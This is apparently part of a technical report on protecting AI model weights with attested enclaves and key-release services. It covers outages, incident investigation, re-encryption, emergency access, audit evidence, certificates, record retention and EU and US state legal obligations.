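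A system that refuses keys whenever something goes wrong will sometimes refuse them to legitimate servers. Suppose the KMS, the verifier and the service that supplies certificate data each work 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent. All three would be working at the same time 99.7% of the time. Of the 5,200 planned restarts in a year, about 16 would fail at the first attempt.

Most of these would succeed on a later attempt, and servers that are already running don't need the key unless they use key leases. During a four-hour KMS outage, only two or three servers would be due to restart, and the developer could postpone those restarts. But if there were also a power cut during the outage, none of the 100 servers could load the model again, and 720,000 requests would go unanswered every hour.

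An expired certificate can have the same effect without a power cut, because every restart fails until someone replaces it. If the developer has built the KMS's certificate into the loader, replacing it changes the loader's measurement, and the new measurement needs approval. The developer can avoid this by building in the certificate of the authority that issues the KMS's certificates. That certificate can last for years, while the KMS renews its own as often as necessary. But the developer should control the authority, since anyone who could obtain a certificate from it could impersonate the KMS.

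A local copy of the certificate data would let servers start when the chipmaker's service is down. Nvidia's template allows this for GPU data. But if the developer updates the copy once a week, its verifier could accept a GPU for up to a week after Nvidia revoked that GPU's certificate. A daily update seems a better compromise.

The KMS and verifier need spare copies too. Trail of Bits explains that AWS stores an ordinary key in several HSMs within one region, so the failure of one machine does no harm. To survive the loss of a whole region, a customer needs keys that AWS copies to other regions. A developer that runs its own KMS has to build this protection itself. Nvidia's template leaves the operator to set up backup servers for Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker.

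Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* tells customers, for security reasons, to run Trustee on a separate group of machines in a trusted environment, away from the servers that run the model. Keeping the spare copies separate in this way also helps after a power cut. If the KMS ran on the GPU servers and needed one of them to start first, neither could start.

### Investigating without the enclave's memory

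Suppose the security team receives the alert about server 37 at 02:36, and the host operator can't explain the second release. On an ordinary server, investigators would copy the memory and look for malicious programs. Here, the enclave prevents both the investigators and the host operator from reading its memory. Restarting the machine in debug mode would erase the memory they wanted to examine, and the KMS would not release the key.

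The team should first stop further key releases by blocking one server, one measurement or the model's key. If it doesn't know the cause, blocking the key is safest, because the same bug or stolen account may affect every server. The other 99 servers can then keep answering requests, but any that restart will stay offline. The developer should therefore suspend the weekly restarts, which would otherwise remove about 14 servers a day.

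Next, the team has to decide whether to shut down server 37. Investigators usually leave a compromised machine running because switching it off destroys the evidence in memory. They have less reason to leave this one running because nobody can read that evidence. If the developer built a diagnostic command into the loader that produces a signed list of running programs and network connections, the team should use it before the shutdown, although an intruder who controls the enclave could falsify the list.

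Most of the useful evidence is outside the enclave, and some of it will change or disappear:

| Evidence to save | Why to save it immediately |
|---|---|
| The release record, the full quote and the machine's event log | The KMS may normally keep only its decision |
| The policy, reference values and revocation lists from that night | Later versions could give a different result |
| The loader's image and launch settings | Engineers may delete old builds |
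| Use records and heartbeats | The logging system may delete them after a set period |
| Storage and network logs | They show whether anyone copied the file or sent out data |
| The host's maintenance and launch logs | The host operator could change them |

The cloud provider may not preserve these records for the developer. Microsoft, for example, makes customers responsible for controlling access to their key vault logs and deleting old ones. During an investigation, the team should copy the relevant logs to storage that the affected administrators cannot access.

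The attestation measurement identifies the exact software on the server, so investigators can run the same image on a test machine with a harmless model. If they have the suspicious requests in readable form, they can resend them with debugging on and watch what happens. This may reveal a bug in the loader or serving software, but it won't show what an intruder did on the original server.

### Re-encrypting the weights

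If a thief may have the data key, the developer can use the storage log to judge how much re-encrypting the weights will help. If nobody has copied the existing encrypted file, the developer can replace it before the stolen key becomes useful.

Changing only the wrapping key is not enough. Trail of Bits warns that after a customer rotates a compromised wrapping key in AWS, the data keys it protected can still be decrypted. AWS's ReEncrypt operation moves a data key from one wrapping key to another without showing it to the caller, but it does not support attestation. An intruder with permission to use ReEncrypt could move the data key to a wrapping key they controlled, then decrypt it. The developer should forbid ReEncrypt for the model's keys and raise an alert if anyone tries it.

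The developer can make this change without interrupting the service. The developer creates the new file, approves its key for the current loader and disables the old key. Servers that are still trustworthy keep running with the weights already in their memory, and each loads the new file at its next weekly restart. The whole fleet would switch to the new file within a week and download 200 TB in total.

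### Emergency access

Many companies have a "break-glass" procedure that gives staff extra access in an emergency, for example so that engineers can log in to a failing server during an outage. Nvidia's design does not let the operator use this procedure to log in where the weights are exposed.

Suppose an engineer adds a login tool to the image to find out why server 61 keeps crashing. The new image has a different measurement, so the server starts but the KMS does not release the decryption key. The engineer can look for the fault on a machine without the weights. Before server 61 can run the model again, either the developer has to review and approve the new measurement or the operator has to restore the approved image. If a review takes four hours, other servers have to handle 28,800 requests that server 61 would have handled.

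A developer should not approve an image with a login tool in advance to avoid the wait, because the host operator could then start that image at any time and log in to a machine that held the weights. It is better to keep reviewers on call and have a second approved image ready without a login tool. The SIEM should also raise an alert each time someone uses emergency access, even when the KMS refuses the key.

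## Use in compliance and audit

A security team reads the logs to decide what to do about server 37 that night. An auditor reads them months later and has to establish that a control existed, that it worked throughout a period, and that the evidence is complete. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, presents key release after attestation as one way to provide assurance about an AI system. The records help with each of the auditor's tasks, but not equally:

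| What the auditor must establish | Records that help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The key-release policy, the loader's source code, and tests that ended in a refusal | Anything that changed after the test |
| It worked throughout the period | Every version of the policy, and each release record with its quote | What an enclave did after it received the key |
| The evidence is complete | Log roots held by an outside witness, and storage and deployment logs kept by other teams | A release that the KMS never logged |

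Auditors need the whole policy history because snapshots can miss temporary changes. A policy that was correct on 1 March and on 31 March could have let any administrator decrypt the weights for ten minutes on 12 March.

Auditors often test a sample of records, but they can check every key release in the KMS log. With 100 servers that restart weekly, the KMS logs about 5,200 planned releases a year. If 1% of them broke the rules, a random sample of 25 would contain no violations about 78% of the time. A script can compare all 5,200 with the policy and the deployment approvals in minutes.

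The auditor should also ask for "hardware quotes" rather than "attestations", because "attestation" can mean an accountant's signed opinion or, as RAND notes, a document that records the approved use of an AI model.

### What the laws require

The four laws below require developers to secure model weights or to publish how they secure them. An enclave is one way to comply, though none of the laws specifically requires one.

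| Law | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of weights, which the developer must follow | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety protocols | 1 January 2027 |
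| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework like California's, plus a yearly independent audit | In force 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, start a year after the duties take effect. The Commission will therefore probably ask a developer what "adequate" means in its case.

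For protecting unreleased weights during use, Appendix 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice lists "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". The Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

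Enclaves are the expected method under the Code, but they aren't compulsory. The Code calls for them "as appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A developer may also use a different safeguard that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download.

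California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. It requires large developers to describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (text from AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the term most naturally covers any weights the public can't download, including those of a model that customers already use.

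SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore use release records to support a claim that it decrypts weights only in enclaves, but the claim is false if even one research cluster has a copy decrypted outside an enclave. A narrower claim, such as "When we serve customers, we decrypt weights only in enclaves", is safer.

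New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article, so older summaries describe text that no longer applies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

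Illinois followed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final act covers the security of unreleased weights, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates in the table. The act requires a yearly audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and with its own framework, so if the framework never mentions enclaves, the auditor has no commitments about them to check.

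The host operator in the example probably has no duties under these state laws. New York excludes companies that only host other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and California and Illinois define a frontier developer as one that trains a model. The developer therefore needs a contract that entitles it to the host's maintenance records, visitor logs and launch logs.

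### When a theft must be reported

The EU Code and California's law treat stolen weights very differently. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a developer has five days to send the AI Office a first report of such a breach. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. An unexplained second key release, like the one to server 37, could create such a suspicion.

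In California, unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to report it. Someone could copy all 2 TB of weights without meeting that definition, although harm caused later with the stolen model might count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), uses the same definition but gives the developer 72 hours to report.

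A developer in both markets should plan for the EU deadline. Five days is short if the security team first has to ask the host operator for its logs.

### Matching the records to the Code

The Code's measures are specific enough to compare with the example's records:

| Measure in the Code | Evidence in the example | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | Storage logs | A search for backups and checkpoints |
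| 256-bit encryption, with keys on a TPM | The encrypted file and the KMS settings | A justification for using a KMS instead of a TPM |
| Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't persist | The loader's source code, its measurement and the release record | Proof that the measured program came from that source |
| Confidential computing, as appropriate | The quote and the verifier's decision | An assessment of physical attacks |
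| A check at least every six months of who and what may access weights | The policy history | A list of accounts that can change the policy |
| Restricted physical access and regular inspections | None | The host operator's visitor and inspection records |

The example deviates from the listed TPM measure. A TPM belongs to one machine, whereas the example keeps its wrapping key in a separate KMS so that the host operator can't reach it. This arguably meets the Code's objective better than a TPM in the host's own server would, but the developer still has to explain the deviation.

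Release records contribute little to the registry because they list only the places where software obtained a key. Under the Code, the registry should cover every place that stores the weights, including disks that nobody has read for a year.

### What the common certificates cover

Customers often ask for a certificate instead of logs. Four names come up repeatedly, and they refer to quite different things:

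| Name | What it is | What it can show about the example |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm's report on a company's controls | Whether the KMS and log controls worked, if the report includes them |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certificate for a system of managing information security | That the developer assesses and handles risks in an organised way |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A US government catalogue of controls, with no certificate of its own | Which properties a good log should have |
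| FIPS 140-3 | A government validation of a cryptographic module | That one version of an HSM or software library passed its tests |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Only a Type 2 report helps an auditor check whether the controls worked during a particular month, such as March. The developer's report may exclude outside suppliers, such as the company that hosts its servers. If it does, it does not cover the guards at the host's building, and the auditor also needs the host's own report.

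An ISO 27001 certificate applies to a stated scope. A company can certify its head office and customer-support systems and leave out the cluster that holds its weights, so anyone reading the certificate should check the scope first.

NIST's catalogue is the most useful of the four for designing the log. Control AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which people or objects were involved. Nvidia's list of SIEM fields doesn't fully meet this requirement because it omits the key ID. AU-9 requires protection against changes to the log, which hash chains and a separate log server help with. AU-5 covers logging failures, and one of its optional additions is to stop the system when logging fails. A KMS that releases a key only after storing the record follows the same principle.

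FIPS 140-3 causes the most misunderstanding. Suppose the developer's KMS uses a validated HSM, but an engineer's mistake in the policy lets every employee decrypt the data key. The HSM will perform each decryption correctly, and its validation will remain accurate. The validation tests covered the module's cryptography and its protection of its own keys, but not the policy on who may use those keys or the GPU memory where the decrypted weights stay for a month. The validation also applies only to particular versions of the HSM, so an auditor should compare the certificate with the installed firmware.

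### The dispute over insiders at cloud companies

Developers also make their own promises, which can be stricter than the law but are hard to compare when each developer describes potential attackers differently. The Code sets a common minimum by requiring signatories to plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. These attackers seem similar to those in RAND's SL3.

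Anthropic's promise led to an argument on an online forum, where critics said the company was not keeping it. Under the earlier version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applied a security standard called ASL-3. Critics said that this standard required protection against corporate espionage teams, and that Anthropic could not meet it while cloud companies ran its models. One critic imagined a senior executive at a cloud company going to a server and reading the weights from its memory. The same critic took the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which lists changes that cloud companies would need to make, as an implicit admission that the changes were not yet in place.

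A defender replied that a developer doesn't need technology that removes all need to trust its suppliers. The defender argued that guards, contracts and the cloud company's own controls on staff can reduce the risk enough, and that the critics had not analysed those controls. The defender believed the weights were in locked-down enclaves that received keys from an HSM as needed, inside buildings designed to limit insiders, and asked for a specific attack that would defeat these protections.

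TEE.fail is such an attack for the Intel and AMD servers it affects, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it would rely on its providers for physical security for now. The critics were therefore right that an enclave alone would not stop a determined executive. Their conclusion that Anthropic broke its policy is less certain, because it depends on whether "corporate espionage teams" includes the leaders of a company's own supplier, and on controls that neither side had seen. The defender's account of the enclaves was also an assumption.

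The Code also leaves unclear whether suppliers' staff count as insiders. It defines insiders as people or AI systems with access to the organisation's sensitive resources, which could include a cloud company's technician, but its human examples are managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and infiltrators. Developers could prevent such disputes by stating whether their commitments cover suppliers' staff with physical access. An auditor could then ask for the contracts, the supplier's SOC 2 report and the records of who entered the building.

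### "Show every system that could decrypt this model in March"

Suppose the example server started on 2 March and ran until the end of the month, and an auditor sends the developer this request. The KMS log for March contains one release record. Sending only that record would answer a narrower question, which system *received* the key in March. The developer can answer the full request in six steps:

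1. It agrees with the auditor on what counts as "this model", since a compressed or fine-tuned version may have its own key. It then lists every data key and wrapping key involved.
2. It collects every version of the key-release policy in force during March. Any machine that satisfied one of them could have obtained the key, whether or not it asked.
3. It looks for earlier releases. A server that received the key in February and kept running could still have it in March.
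4. It lists everyone who could get around the policy, such as administrators who can change it and people who hold a backup of the wrapping key.
5. It checks the registry of stored weights for unencrypted copies, because a machine that holds one needs no key.
6. It gives the auditor the log's roots from the end of February and the end of March, with a consistency proof, and compares the releases with the storage and deployment logs.

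The answer might look like this:

| System or people | Could they decrypt the model? | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| The example server | Yes, from 2 March | The release record and full quote |
| A test server | Yes, until it stopped on 5 March | Its release record from 20 February and its shutdown log |
| Other servers with the approved loader | No, because the policy named only these two processors | The policy history |
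| A research cluster | Yes, all month, through a staff account | The account's permissions and the KMS log |
| Two KMS administrators acting together | Yes, by changing the policy | The list of roles and the record of approvals |
| The spare KMS | Yes, if someone had activated it | The inventory of key backups |

The single release record has become five entries with a "yes". The research cluster matters most because it isn't an enclave and the log records only an account.

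Auditors should treat the test server's shutdown log with caution if the host operator wrote it. A final signed heartbeat on 5 March is consistent with a shutdown, but the operator could also have blocked later heartbeats. An expired key lease would be better evidence that the server lost access.

Even if every document passes its checks, a thief may have the data key, an unregistered copy of the weights or a processor key that can forge quotes. The auditor can search the developer's storage for files of about 2 TB, which would find a forgotten backup but not a copy that a thief had split up or compressed. The developer should state these limits in its answer, and a responsible manager should sign a list of the unencrypted copies the company knows about.

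### How long to keep the records

None of these rules sets a period specifically for key-release logs, but they set periods for related documents:

| Document | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a serious incident | Five years | EU Code |
| Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safety measures | Ten years after the model goes on the market | EU Code |
| The unredacted version of information removed from a published document | Five years | California and Illinois |
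| The full report of the yearly audit | While a frontier model is in use, plus five years | Illinois, engrossed version |

Keeping release records and policy versions for ten years seems sensible, since they are small and an investigation may begin long after a theft. The developer must also keep what is needed to check them. A measurement recorded in 2026 will be of little use in 2036 without the loader's source code, the build tools, the approved reference values and the chipmaker's certificates from that time.

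Use records need a shorter retention period. They show when each account used the model, which can reveal an employee's working hours. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. A developer could, for example, delete use records after a year and keep them longer only if they are part of an investigation.

If the log is a Merkle tree, the developer can delete an old record without breaking the log by erasing the record and the random value added to it but keeping the hash. Proofs for the remaining records still work, and nobody can realistically recover the deleted record from its hash. The auditor can see that an entry existed but not what it contained, so the developer should also log each deletion and the rule that allowed it.

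Release records and policy histories also contain personal data, such as the names of the administrators who approved a change. The developer has a good reason to keep the names, because they show who was responsible.

### Auditors' independence and access

The Code describes an independent outside party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. It calls for regular outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. Illinois requires an audit of large developers. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the engrossed version of the bill forbids making payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be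 lenient.

Technical work can also compromise an auditor's independence. A firm that reviewed the loader's source code, runs the verifier or sold the developer its KMS would be judging its own work if it audited the key releases. The witness that signs the log's roots has a narrower role, but it also should not be the only party to judge whether the log is complete.

The engrossed Illinois text grants an independent auditor all materials reasonably necessary, but lets the developer require review on its premises and restrict notes and copies. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor unable to show later what the log contained. The developer can solve this by letting the auditor keep a copy of the log's latest root, which reveals nothing useful about the model or its users. The auditor can then check next year's log against it.
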